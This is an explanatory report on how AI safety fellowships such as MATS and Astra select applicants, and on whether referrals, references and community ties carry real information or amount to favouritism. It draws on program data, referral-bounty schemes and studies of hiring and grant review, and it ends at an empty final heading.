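# Referrals, prior contact and community ties in admissions to AI safety programs

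## How safety programs select people, and four ways a connection can help

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Many people enter it through a safety program, a selective fellowship or training program that prepares them for research or policy work in the field. These programs reject most applicants, and they decide partly on recommendations from people their organizers know. Such connections can give a program accurate information about an applicant's ability, but they can also simply favour insiders. Distinguishing between the two requires some knowledge of how programs select people.

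MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment Theory Scholars) is the best documented of these programs. It pairs fellows with established researchers, and its winter 2027 program runs full time for twelve weeks in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows receive a $19,200 stipend along with travel, housing and weekday meals, and about 80% of those who apply for an extension of six to twelve months get one. A place can therefore lead to more than a year of paid research. Astra is a comparable five-month, in-person program at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists support of $8,400 a month, plus roughly $15,000 a month of computing for fellows who run experiments. Constellation gives no acceptance rate for Astra.

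Places are scarce mainly because mentors have limited time. A MATS fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Some of the scarcity is deliberate. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors, and the program ran with 57.

### Where the programs came from

Many of AI safety's early members came from two communities. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford. Some of its members concluded that preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI was among the best uses of money and of a career. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. People there discussed how to reason well and argued about the dangers of machines smarter than humans, years before most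 computer scientists took the subject seriously. The two communities overlapped heavily, and between them they had readers, reading groups and eventually a large funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

MATS grew out of this community. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the first trial in late 2021 with an Open Philanthropy grant and no open application round. As SERI described it at the time, the organizers asked mentors from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course based in Cambridge, to name promising participants, and then interviewed them. Those selected spent six weeks doing paid part-time work, each explaining and extending an existing piece of alignment research. Evan Hubinger, the only research mentor, judged the written work, which determined who stayed.

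MATS began taking open applications in summer 2022. Its *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and the acceptance rate was 33%. By summer 2025 the rate had fallen to 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For most of this period, each mentor or team ran its own section of the fellowship, called a stream, and chose its own fellows. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant to the sixth cohort reported that twelve of the 40 mentors interviewed them and five accepted them, which was apparently unusual.

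The programs still include people from the old communities, but are no longer made up entirely of them. The head of the team that chooses MATS fellows used to organize EA and AI safety groups in Boston, while many of the research managers came from universities, government or industry. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors on Constellation's list for Astra, 13 work at Coefficient Giving. The programs also create new ties. At least three former Astra fellows are now Astra mentors.

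### The MATS analysis

Most of the available figures on admission to safety programs come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of applications from five cohorts, dated 10 May 2026. It is on a website separate from MATS's own and names no author or publisher, and MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly. Its contents suggest that someone at MATS or working for it wrote the analysis. Whoever wrote it had applicants' files, mentors' ratings and an alumni survey, and made recommendations for the autumn 2026 round. One passage also credits a labelling step to a person by first name, and MATS's staff list includes someone with that first name who runs applications.

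The tables in the MATS analysis deserve more trust than its commentary. The text repeatedly puts the number of applicants who reached the last stage at about 600, but the stage-by-stage count gives 804. The text also describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but the table above that passage shows the share falling from 44% to 35%. The analysis comprises 31 studies with no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so a few of the smaller effects are probably due to chance. It also covers only one program, whose applicants may differ from those of other programs.

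With those reservations, the stage counts in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* give the clearest view of a selection process from start to finish. They cover the summer 2026 cohort, the first at MATS with a fully central review.

| Step | Applicants left | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
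| Taken up by a stream (test, interview or similar) | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

The 5.7% acceptance rate for 2026 is the newest available. It falls between the two figures for 2025 (4.3% and 7%), which differ only in who counts as an applicant, so it does not show that MATS became easier to enter after summer 2025.

Marta, an invented applicant, analyses data for a hospital in Porto and has done one small machine-learning project. On the application form, she describes her background and motivation and picks the "empirical" track, the broad area for people who run experiments on AI systems. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, screens the forms and removes applicants who clearly fall short of a minimum standard, which leaves nine in ten.

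Next, a language model grades her materials against written rubrics and the program combines the grades into a composite score between 0 and 4. Research skills make up half of it, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The technical part is itself half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Suppose Marta gets 3 for research, 2 for machine learning, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical grade is then 2.7. The rubric also multiplies the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether her experience is direct, adjacent or distant from the streams she wants. Hers is adjacent, so:

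0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.67

Empirical applicants who reached stream review averaged 2.46. With the same grades, Marta would score 2.30 with "distant" experience and 2.90 with "direct" experience. People who have already had a chance to do safety research therefore score higher, even though the score includes no question about whom they know.

High scorers go on to the streams. Some people below the cut-off also advanced, which explains part of the gap between 600 and 804. According to the MATS analysis, these included 14 people with an excellent coding test and 133 whom the language model had recommended to particular streams. Marta now chooses the streams she wants. Each stream reviews its own applicants, often with a work test or an interview, and ranks them. About three quarters of the people who reach this step go no further. Mentors, who may know an applicant or her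 referees, have the most influence here.

An applicant is "ranked" if at least one stream puts them on its preference list. In summer 2026, 189 applicants were ranked, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waitlist. The MATS analysis uses ranking as its main outcome because cohort size limits the number of offers, whereas a ranking shows that some stream wanted the applicant.

The analysis uses the AUC to measure how well a score such as the composite separates ranked applicants from the others. The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly drawn unranked one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect measure would give 1. Suppose streams ranked two applicants, with scores of 3.0 and 2.2, and passed over three others, with scores of 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5. The ranked applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible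 ranked-unranked pairs (the exception is 2.2 against 2.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an actual AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 for the 791 whom the streams could consider. The toy example shows why the AUC drops. With a cut-off at 2.1, the two weakest applicants are removed before any stream sees them. The score orders one of the two remaining pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.5. Much of the 0.82 reflects the program's own use of the score to screen applicants, so 0.68 is the better guide to what streams wanted.

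A high AUC is evidence about how programs choose applicants, but it is only weak evidence about applicants' ability. In three MATS cohorts, a timed coding test predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but the same analysis found almost no relation between test scores and the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. A connection that predicts ranking may likewise have little relation to ability. Nobody could check this for the summer 2026 cohort because the program had not begun when the analysis appeared.

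### Four routes

Marta's story so far assumes she had no help. There are four places where a connection could have changed it.

Marta could not apply to MATS until she knew it existed. Perhaps a former classmate sent her the link. This is a referral, which means telling someone about a program or urging them to apply, and it need not include any judgement of the person's ability. Programs solicit referrals. MATS asks readers of its winter 2027 announcement to pass it to people who would be a strong fit. In 2023, SERI MATS let anyone recommend a person, whom staff would then contact. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, links to a referral form in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Some organizations pay for referrals. The classmate's message brings Marta into the applicant pool, but if no reviewer hears of it, it does not change her chances at any later step.

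Being vouched for has its effect later in the process and influences different people. A reference is a named person's judgement of an applicant, given to the program, and that person is the referee. Marta could list two referees in 2026, and the streams could read what they wrote. Her supervisor at the hospital praises her carefully. Another applicant has the same praise from an in-network referee, meaning someone who works in AI safety or whom the program's organizers or mentors know. A mentor can weigh the second letter better, perhaps because they have seen how the referee's earlier recommendations turned out. The mentor may also just trust a friend. MATS tells applicants that strong references from "known researchers, professors, or reputable professionals" are significant signals. Applicants with a referee at a safety organization reached the rankings more often than others, which fits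 both explanations.

Now suppose that Marta also applied last year, and that a mentor remembers her work test. This is prior contact, which means any earlier dealing between applicant and program, including training under a mentor. The program can rely on its own observation of her, so no third person has to speak for her. Prior contact is common. In the MATS analysis, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before. First-hand knowledge of someone's work is among the best evidence a program can have, but a program has it only about people who already got some opportunity. A mentor may also prefer an applicant they know to an equally good one they don't.

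The last route doesn't require knowing anyone. Marta writes in her application that future AI systems might escape human control, in the terms a regular reader of LessWrong would use, and a reviewer with the same worries sees her as a serious candidate. Programs openly ask for something like this. MATS lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities mentors look for, and Constellation wants applicants to Astra's strategy stream to have strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI. They have good reasons, since a fellow with no interest in the problem may leave the field as soon as the stipend ends. But people mostly pick up an outlook and its vocabulary from the people around them, so an equally able applicant who came to the subject through aviation safety, for example, could have thought just as hard about it and still sound less convincing.

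One connection can help an applicant in several of these ways. The course mentors whom SERI consulted in 2021 brought people to the organizers' attention and vouched for them. The course had also taught those people the field's concerns. Admissions records rarely make it possible to separate these effects. For example, a researcher recorded only as Marta's referee may also have told her to apply and taught her what to say.

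Homophily, the tendency of people to have ties with people like themselves, affects all four routes. In a hypothetical program with 100 fellows, 60 of them from EA, each fellow tells five acquaintances about the next round, and four of the five share the fellow's background. The news reaches 500 people, 280 of them (56%) from EA. If a fifth of all qualified people belong to EA, an announcement that reached qualified people at random would have an audience that was 20% EA. This gap arises before reviewers are involved, and it can arise even if fellows don't prefer EA friends, because people make friends at the universities, offices and forums where they already spend their time.

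## How word of a program spreads, and what paid referrals reward

The influence of friends and colleagues on an applicant pool depends partly on where else people could have seen the program announced. In 2023, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and on two job boards. One board belonged to AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course that supplied the first MATS fellows, and the other to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in EA. Someone who used none of these groups or sites probably needed a friend to mention the program.

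MATS had a reason to recruit close to its own community. Critics had complained that training programs were supplying skilled people to companies that make AI more powerful, and MATS replied that it designed its outreach to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, has the same worry, since its graduates could use those skills just as well in ordinary AI development. In 2025 it advertised in what it called "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours board, Slack groups and its own mailing list, to reach people who already knew something about AI safety. It received about 280 applications and selected 31 people.

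Advertising of this kind screens potential applicants early for their outlook, but it does so crudely, because an engineer who has worried about AI for years won't see the advertisement if they read other websites.

MATS tried to reach a wider audience for its summer 2023 cohort by posting on Twitter, getting a mention on the channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and advertising more to the fast-growing AI safety student groups. The staff expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but while applications were still open they had not seen a large influx from the new sources. Student groups bring in younger people from more universities, but their members already know about AI safety. When a forum reader asked whether the program would keep recruiting mainly from the EA and LessWrong communities, MATS answered that it wanted more senior researchers, but that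 its advertising relied on the rest of the AI safety community to reach them, and this did not seem to be happening.

The MATS summer 2023 cohort drew 461 applicants, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). By summer 2026 the pool was nearly five times as large, based on the count of completed applications in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), part of the MATS analysis. A pool that size must extend well beyond the program's original acquaintances, though the count doesn't show where the growth came from. Programs across the field still use EA channels. In 2026, for example, the opportunity board on effectivealtruism.org listed Constellation's Astra fellowship, with "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among the benefits.

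### How applicants say they heard

Programs often ask applicants how they heard of them but publish little about the answers. MATS charted 381 responses from its summer 2023 interest form and concluded that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and EA communities. The form went to people considering applying, so the chart is better evidence about the program's audience than about the people it admitted. For later cohorts, the summary of the MATS analysis gives findings on references, coding tests and returning applicants, but none on how people learned of the program.

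In 2023, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran a summer research fellowship on AI and other catastrophic risks. It received 631 applications and accepted 31 people. Applicants had most often heard of the fellowship through personal connections and EA sources. ERA compared the number of fellows from each source with the number it would expect if every source had the same acceptance rate, and the two were fairly close. Connections therefore seem to have influenced who applied much more than who got in.

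That comparison is weak evidence. At ERA's overall rate, a source that produced 60 applications would yield about three fellows, but the number could easily be one or five by chance. Equal rates also wouldn't show that applicants were treated equally, because those from one source may have been stronger on average. Someone who heard of the fellowship from a newsletter may also have had a well-connected referee.

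There is some evidence that where a program advertises affects who applies. CHERI, a Swiss organization that ran a similar summer program in 2022, advertised through EA Slack groups, personal messages and a conference, as well as Swiss university newsletters. One of its organizers, commenting on *Assessing SERI/CHERI/CERI summer program impact by surveying fellows*, reported that most of the applicants who were new to research on existential risk came through the newsletters. The organizer gave no numbers and did not say how many of these newcomers were admitted.

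### Who thinks they have a chance

People who see an announcement still have to decide whether applying is worth their time. MATS deliberately made its 2023 application hard, with difficult questions and tasks set by mentors. Rocket and colleagues accepted that this would discourage some promising people, because the program preferred losing a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. The training phase accepted 15% of applicants overall, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from zero to 31%. Somebody who knows a former fellow may find out which mentors are realistic choices instead of having to guess.

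Advice about how long to spend on an application can matter just as much. ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on its form, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. ERA called the request unrealistic and a mistake. A friend from an earlier round could have warned an applicant who took it literally that she was competing with people who ignored it.

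Encouragement also affects whether people try again. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety*, written by a student, describes a friend who spent over two hours applying to the introductory course of their university's AI safety club. The club rejected him, and he lost interest and turned to ordinary machine-learning engineering. His case shows that a student group can turn people away long before they reach a fellowship, even though fellowships rely on such groups to spread the word. We can't tell from one story how common this is, or whether the friend would have done good safety research.

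A friend who tells someone about a program may help them more by explaining the field's priorities than by passing on the link. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. In *Lateral Workshop Applications*, Jacob, one of its organizers, wrote that most of the applications that fell short came from people who had not absorbed these priorities. He guessed that people learn them "through diffusion", from many sources over time. Unlike a poster in a university corridor, half an hour with someone in the field could speed that up considerably.

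### What the bounties pay for

Some programs pay for referrals. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) runs a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In an early round, it offered $500 for each referred person it accepted and $100 for each one it interviewed. It expected to interview 20 to 40 people and accept 5 to 15. When asked why it was offering money, PIBBSS said that applications so far had met its expectations, but that much of the program's value depended on who the fellows were, so finding the best candidates justified extra spending.

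PIBBSS defined a referral as being the first to tell someone about the fellowship or being the main reason they applied, so the payment rewards people for bringing in applicants, whether or not they can judge them. If PIBBSS accepts Marta, the former classmate who first sent her the link can claim $500, even if they haven't spoken for years and he has no idea whether she can do research. Her supervisor, who has watched her work every day and writes a careful reference, gets nothing unless he also told her about the fellowship first or persuaded her to apply.

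The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship (CAIRF) pays on similar terms. Its referral form offered $200 for each person accepted into a three-month program starting in January 2026. Referrers can say why they are recommending someone, but don't have to. If several people name the same candidate, the first to submit the form gets the money. CAIRF pays nothing for candidates who have already applied or been in touch with it, and its own staff and mentors can't claim, nor can the staff of four other organizations. These rules reward referrals of people the program would otherwise have missed, and they stop insiders from earning money on applicants they may help to choose.

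PIBBSS was looser in letting people claim payment for referrals they had made before the offer existed. Those payments can't have prompted the referrals. By 2025 PIBBSS had dropped the interview payment from its terms and offered $300 for each referred person who became a fellow, paid to the referrer or to a charity of their choice.

### The grocery-store experiment

Nobody seems to have tested a referral bounty in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from a 13-month randomized trial across all 238 stores of a grocery chain in eastern Europe, reported in *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2022). One group of stores changed nothing. In a second group, the firm told workers how to refer people for jobs but offered no money, and in three more it also offered a bonus of €50, €90 or €120. The largest bonus was 40% of a cashier's monthly take-home pay. The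 referrer received €15 when the firm hired the person, and the rest if both of them still worked there five months later.

Bigger bonuses brought in more people. Stores that offered no money got no referrals, and even at €120 only 5% of new workers came through the scheme. The firm measured quality mainly by how long people stayed, because about half of its new cashiers left within five months. Workers referred for €50 were 85% less likely to leave in a given month than similar workers who came by other routes. The difference fell to 40% at €90 and 35% at €120.

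Friebel and colleagues explain the drop by supposing that workers who care about their friends refer only those who suit the job, but that for a larger payment they will also refer friends who suit it less well. The comparison rests on 85 hires, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because a larger bonus gave the new worker more reason to stay for a friend's sake, which should have improved retention, yet retention got worse.

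The result does not transfer directly to a fellowship. The grocery chain hired 85 of the 88 people its workers referred, against roughly a fifth of other applicants, so referrers' judgement was almost the only filter. A safety program rejects most applicants and pays referrers only for those it admits. A generous bounty could therefore lower the quality of referred applicants without changing the quality of fellows, if reviewers could reliably tell strong applicants from weak ones. The main drawback would then be the extra time reviewers spent on applications.

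Reviewers make mistakes, though, and a larger pool gives them more chances to. Suppose a small bounty attracts 20 people, 10 of them suitable, and a large one attracts 60, 15 of them suitable. The program accepts 40% of suitable applicants and 4% of the others. With the small bounty, it can expect to accept 4 suitable fellows and 0.4 unsuitable ones. With the large bounty, it can expect 6 suitable fellows and 1.8 unsuitable ones. It gains two suitable fellows, but the share of accepted applicants who are unsuitable rises from 9% to 23%.

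Paying referrers when a candidate is accepted encourages a little judgement, because a referrer who wants the money has to think about who might get in. But a bad guess wastes only the time it took to send a message. The referrer also has to predict only the program's decision, which may be a poor guide to how well the person will do research. The grocery chain held back most of the bonus until the new worker had stayed for five months, whereas PIBBSS and CAIRF attached no condition about a fellow's later work.

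The complete absence of unpaid referrals probably doesn't carry over to AI safety programs either. In surveys, people described grocery jobs as unattractive, and workers who cared about their friends may have hesitated to suggest one. When the chain later extended the scheme to its other jobs, which people liked better, referrals made up three times as large a share of hires in those jobs as in the stores. People recommend paid research fellowships for free, as MATS and GovAI evidently expect when they ask for referrals without offering money, so a bounty may go largely to people who would have made the referral anyway.

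Formal referral schemes miss much word of mouth. Of 154 surveyed cashiers who joined during the trial, 27% had heard of the job from a friend or relative at the firm, several times the share who came through the scheme. Counting referral bounties would probably understate word of mouth at a fellowship in the same way.

### New disciplines or the same circle

PIBBSS wanted ecologists, neuroscientists, legal theorists, linguists and others who might never look at an AI safety job board. But it announced its first referral bounty on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and posted its 2025 offer on the EA Forum too. Readers of those forums were the most likely to see the offers, and their friends were the most likely to have heard of the fellowship already. Workers in the grocery trial tended to refer people like themselves, and forum readers may well do the same.

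The bounty could still be useful. A forum reader may have a sister in ecology or an old flatmate who studies voting systems, and $300 might be enough to make the reader think of them. PIBBSS said in 2025 that it wanted people to "seriously think about who they can refer". That is sensible to pay for, since the obvious candidates come to mind without much thought. Paying the first person to tell a candidate about the program rewards this kind of search. Paying for encouragement does so less clearly, because it also rewards nudging a friend from the same reading group who had been meaning to apply.

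The program's admissions standards also determine which referrals pay. If a fellowship favours people who already know the field, a referrer might give a friend from the community a 10% chance of admission and an ecologist 3%. A $300 bounty is then worth an average of $30 for naming the friend and $9 for naming the ecologist. PIBBSS set out to recruit from ecology and similar fields, so the ecologist could easily be the better bet there. The same offer would therefore encourage referrers to look outside their own circle at PIBBSS and within it at a more conventional program. The early $100 for an interview also made an unusual candidate more worth naming, because she could earn the referrer something without being admitted.

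Neither PIBBSS nor CAIRF appears to have published how many bounties it paid or which fields the referred fellows came from, so outsiders can't tell which effect was larger. Programs also have other ways to reach strangers. In May 2026 a former Google employee posted an appeal to laid-off technology workers on LinkedIn. According to *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, it led to 27 calls within 24 hours and, with a small grant to run it as an advertisement, was shown 118,000 times in 12 days. Those calls won't necessarily lead to good applications. But the appeal, like CHERI's notices in the university newsletters, appeared where people outside the field were already looking for work, whereas a bounty announced on the EA Forum reaches them only if a reader passes it on.

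## When a recommendation carries real information

Marta's supervisor at the hospital, unlike the classmate who sent her the link, knows what she does when an analysis fails, whether she checks a result that looks too good, and how long she can work without help. A mentor would learn little of this from an application form or an afternoon's test, which is the main reason to ask for references.

The mentor also has to know what a referee means by a word like "excellent". Some supervisors use it for one student in twenty, and others use it for half of them. A mentor who has read several letters from the same researcher, and then worked with the people he recommended, knows how much weight to give his praise. The mentor has no such history with Marta's supervisor.

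Referees also differ in what they risk. A safety researcher who recommends people to the same few mentors every year will lose the mentors' trust if those people do poorly. The hospital supervisor will probably never write to MATS again, so he would lose nothing by exaggerating. He may be honest, but the mentor can't tell him apart from a referee who exaggerates.

A mentor who likes a referee, or expects to need his help next year, may accept a weaker applicant than she otherwise would.

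### What employers trust

Employers in AI safety rely heavily on the word of people they know. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their hiring needs. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews and wrote the report, concluded that the dominant signal in hiring was direct collaboration with a "calibrated" reference, meaning a referee whose praise matches how good people turn out to be. Having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, counted for far more than credentials, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic letters helped little because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

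Teichman traces this to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few junior people, so an organization that hires the wrong person loses supervision time it can't easily replace. Mentors in a safety program have the same problem on a smaller scale.

MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of interview impressions. It records what employers believe, but doesn't measure whether the people they hired on a colleague's word did better than other hires. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion, since its fellows leave with the kind of reference that employers say they want.

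An employer choosing among former fellows can expect each of them to have a safety researcher who supervised their work, but most people applying to a fellowship have never had such a supervisor, and many are applying to get one. A program that gave references as much weight as employers do would favour people who already had part of what it offers.

Even a supervisor may not have seen enough to judge an applicant. Employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A referee who knows an applicant from a few evenings in a reading group has seen much less. If that referee works in AI safety, the mentor may know exactly how to interpret the praise, but the referee still has little to report.

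### Why equal applicants can have unequal chances

A small calculation shows how much it can matter whether a program knows the referee, even if nobody there does favours. Suppose applicants' ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so about 2% of applicants are above 2. We can represent each reference as the applicant's true ability plus a random error with standard deviation s, where s is 0.5 for a referee the program knows and 2 for one it doesn't. The unknown referee may be just as good a judge of people, because his larger error can come entirely from the reader's uncertainty about what his words mean.

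A sensible program won't take the number at face value. A very high reference usually owes something to a lucky error, so the best estimate of ability is closer to the average:

estimate = reference × 1/(1 + s²)

The multiplier is 0.8 for a known referee and 0.2 for an unknown one. Suppose Marta and another applicant both get a reference of 2, hers from the hospital supervisor and his from a researcher the program knows. The program estimates his ability at 1.6 and hers at 0.4. If it admits anyone whose estimate is at least 1.5, he gets in and she doesn't. Marta would need a reference of 7.5 to get in on her reference alone.

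References have a variance of 1 + s², and multiplying them by 1/(1 + s²) gives estimates with a variance of 1/(1 + s²). The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of 0.89 with a known referee and 0.45 with an unknown one. The bar of 1.5 is 1.68 standard deviations above the mean for applicants with known referees and 3.35 for those with unknown referees. Although the two groups are equally able, about 4.7% of the first group pass, compared with about 0.04%, or one in 2,500, of the second.

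Now suppose everyone also takes a work test, whose result equals ability plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. The program weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Its prior knowledge of applicants in general also counts, with a precision of 1, and pulls every estimate towards 0. With a known referee, the estimate is (4 × reference + test)/6. With an unknown referee, it is (reference + 4 × test)/9, so the test gets four times the weight of the reference.

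| | Known referee | Unknown referee |
|---|---|---|
| Share admitted, reference only | 4.7% | 0.04% |
| Share admitted, reference and test | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Chance of admission at ability 2, reference only | 60% | 0.3% |
| Chance of admission at ability 2, reference and test | 67% | 22% |

A reference can therefore be informative and still shut out strangers who are just as able. A program that asks for an in-network referee, as Astra does, may only want to judge its applicants accurately, but a strong applicant without such a referee is still at a disadvantage. The test barely changes the odds for people with known referees, but it raises the admission rate for the others more than fiftyfold because it lets them show their ability regardless of who vouches for them.

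Applicants with unknown referees are at a disadvantage because the program, like safety programs in general, rejects most applicants. When it knows little about someone, its estimate stays near the average, which is far below the bar. A program that accepted most applicants would instead favor those with unknown referees. If the bar were −0.5 and only references counted, about 87% of them would pass, against 71% of applicants with known referees.

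The error sizes are invented, and a real program can only guess at them. If a program treats the hospital supervisor's letter as nearly worthless when the letter is quite accurate, it turns away good people for no gain. The test helps only to the extent that it measures ability, which is doubtful for MATS's coding test.

### Telling information from favours

An honest program in this example admits people with known referees about a hundred times as often as others, so a gap in admission rates can't by itself prove favouritism. Researchers usually look at how people do after selection instead. When the program uses references alone, the applicants it admits with a known referee have an average ability of 1.87, against 1.62 for the others it admits, because it makes fewer mistakes about them. If it then adds 0.5 to its estimate of everyone with a known referee, as a favour, the average ability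 of those it admits from that group falls to 1.45, below that of the others. If connected people do better than others after selection, their connections probably carried information, and if they do worse, favours probably helped some of them get in.

A smaller favour could go unnoticed, because with a bonus of 0.25 the connected group still averages 1.66, slightly better than the strangers. Bramoullé and Huremović (*Promotion through Connections*, 2017, last revised June 2026) point out that a connection can bring both information and favours, and that comparing later performance doesn't show how large each effect is.

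*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) compared referred and non-referred workers at nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. The firms were more likely to hire referred applicants, although these applicants had similar skills to the others. Once hired, referred workers were about as productive as others on most measures, but they quit less often, and those at the high-tech firms produced more patents.

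The firms' preference for referred applicants doesn't seem to have hurt them, which is evidence against large-scale favouritism. But in most jobs, referrals brought in people who stayed, as the smaller bonuses did in the grocery trial, rather than people who were more productive. A firm saves money when people stay, but a twelve-week fellowship gains much less from it. The patent results, which are the closest in the data to safety research, may mean that engineers can recognize good inventors, or that people invent more when they already have a friend to work with. An employee can also refer someone without having judged their work, so the results apply only loosely to references.

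### Grant reviewers who know the work

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, has committees of working scientists score grant applications. A reviewer who works on the same problem as an applicant can judge the proposal better than other reviewers, but may also want that problem to get funding. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, separated the two effects using almost 100,000 applications.

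The economist Danielle Li needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Biomedical scientists often apply with research that is nearly finished, and many publish it even if they get no grant. Li matched the titles of applications to articles on the same topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for the work. She measured the quality of each proposal, funded or not, by how many citations those articles later received.

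Li counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused connections with quality. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers on the committee but by different numbers of "permanent" reviewers, who serve four-year terms, assess more proposals and have more influence than temporary reviewers. The two kinds of reviewer have similar publication records, and many people serve as both at different times.

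Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Most of that increase was bias, which helped applicants regardless of the quality of their proposals and had about the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees were also over 50% more responsive to quality when a permanent member had cited the applicant. A connection could hurt someone with a weak proposal, because the reviewer could see its faults more easily.

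Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants like any others, the research they funded would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, which is a modest advantage. However, the abstract of *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) describes a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose work was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations.

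Li's result is only partly reassuring for a fellowship. NIH rules bar an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so Li studied only reviewers who had read and used the applicant's work. A mentor who has cited an applicant's work is in a similar position. But few applicants to a training program have written much that anyone could cite, and the connections that help them are more often personal, such as a former supervisor or a friendship with the mentor. NIH excludes people with ties of this kind.

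The estimate also covers only people who applied. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said that a student from a minority group or a rural institution might look at a "clubby" field and decide not to enter it. Citations to funded work can't measure that loss.

### Committees drawn by lottery

Spain let professors evaluate candidates they had close ties to, which NIH forbids, and it chose the evaluators at random. From 2002 to 2006, academics who wanted to become associate or full professors had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven. After applications closed, officials drew the committee from a drum that held one ball for each eligible professor. Two candidates might each have a former adviser in the drum, but only one of those advisers might be drawn. Across enough such cases, any consistent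 difference in the candidates' results must come from having an adviser on the committee.

Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, found that the lottery assigned 832 professors to evaluate their own doctoral students, and only 22 stepped down despite the law's conflict-of-interest rules. Because so few withdrew, they could compare close ties with distant ones across 967 exams and some 30,000 applications, about 11% of which succeeded.

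An adviser or coauthor on the committee raised a candidate's chance of promotion by 9 percentage points, or 78%. Such a connection helped about as much as being one standard deviation above average in publications, citations, doctoral students and thesis committee service all at once. A colleague from the candidate's own university raised the chance by 35%, and a weak tie, such as a professor who had once sat on the candidate's thesis committee, raised it by 19%. Sharing a coauthor or adviser with a committee member made no detectable difference.

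Zinovyeva and Bagues then followed the successful candidates for five years. Those whose adviser, coauthor or colleague had been on the committee had weaker research records than other successful candidates, before and after the exam. Those with a weak tie on the committee did somewhat better later than the others. The difference was clearest among new associate professors, for whom each additional weak tie was associated with a later record 0.25 standard deviations better.

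Close colleagues may know things a publication list leaves out, such as how well someone teaches or how willingly they help others. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept that such knowledge could explain some of the advantage but doubt that it explains all of it, because evaluators in a survey ranked publications in indexed journals as the most important factor. In the published version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) conclude that bias outweighs any gain in information when the evaluator is an adviser, colleague or coauthor, and that weaker links "may improve the efficiency" of selection.

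A mentor choosing between her own former student and strangers is in much the same position as the Spanish adviser. If she has only met an applicant at a workshop, or once read a draft of theirs, the tie is weaker, and the Spanish results are more encouraging about such ties. They don't cover a letter from a third person, who may know the applicant well and the mentor only slightly, or the reverse.

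### How much is information and how much is favour

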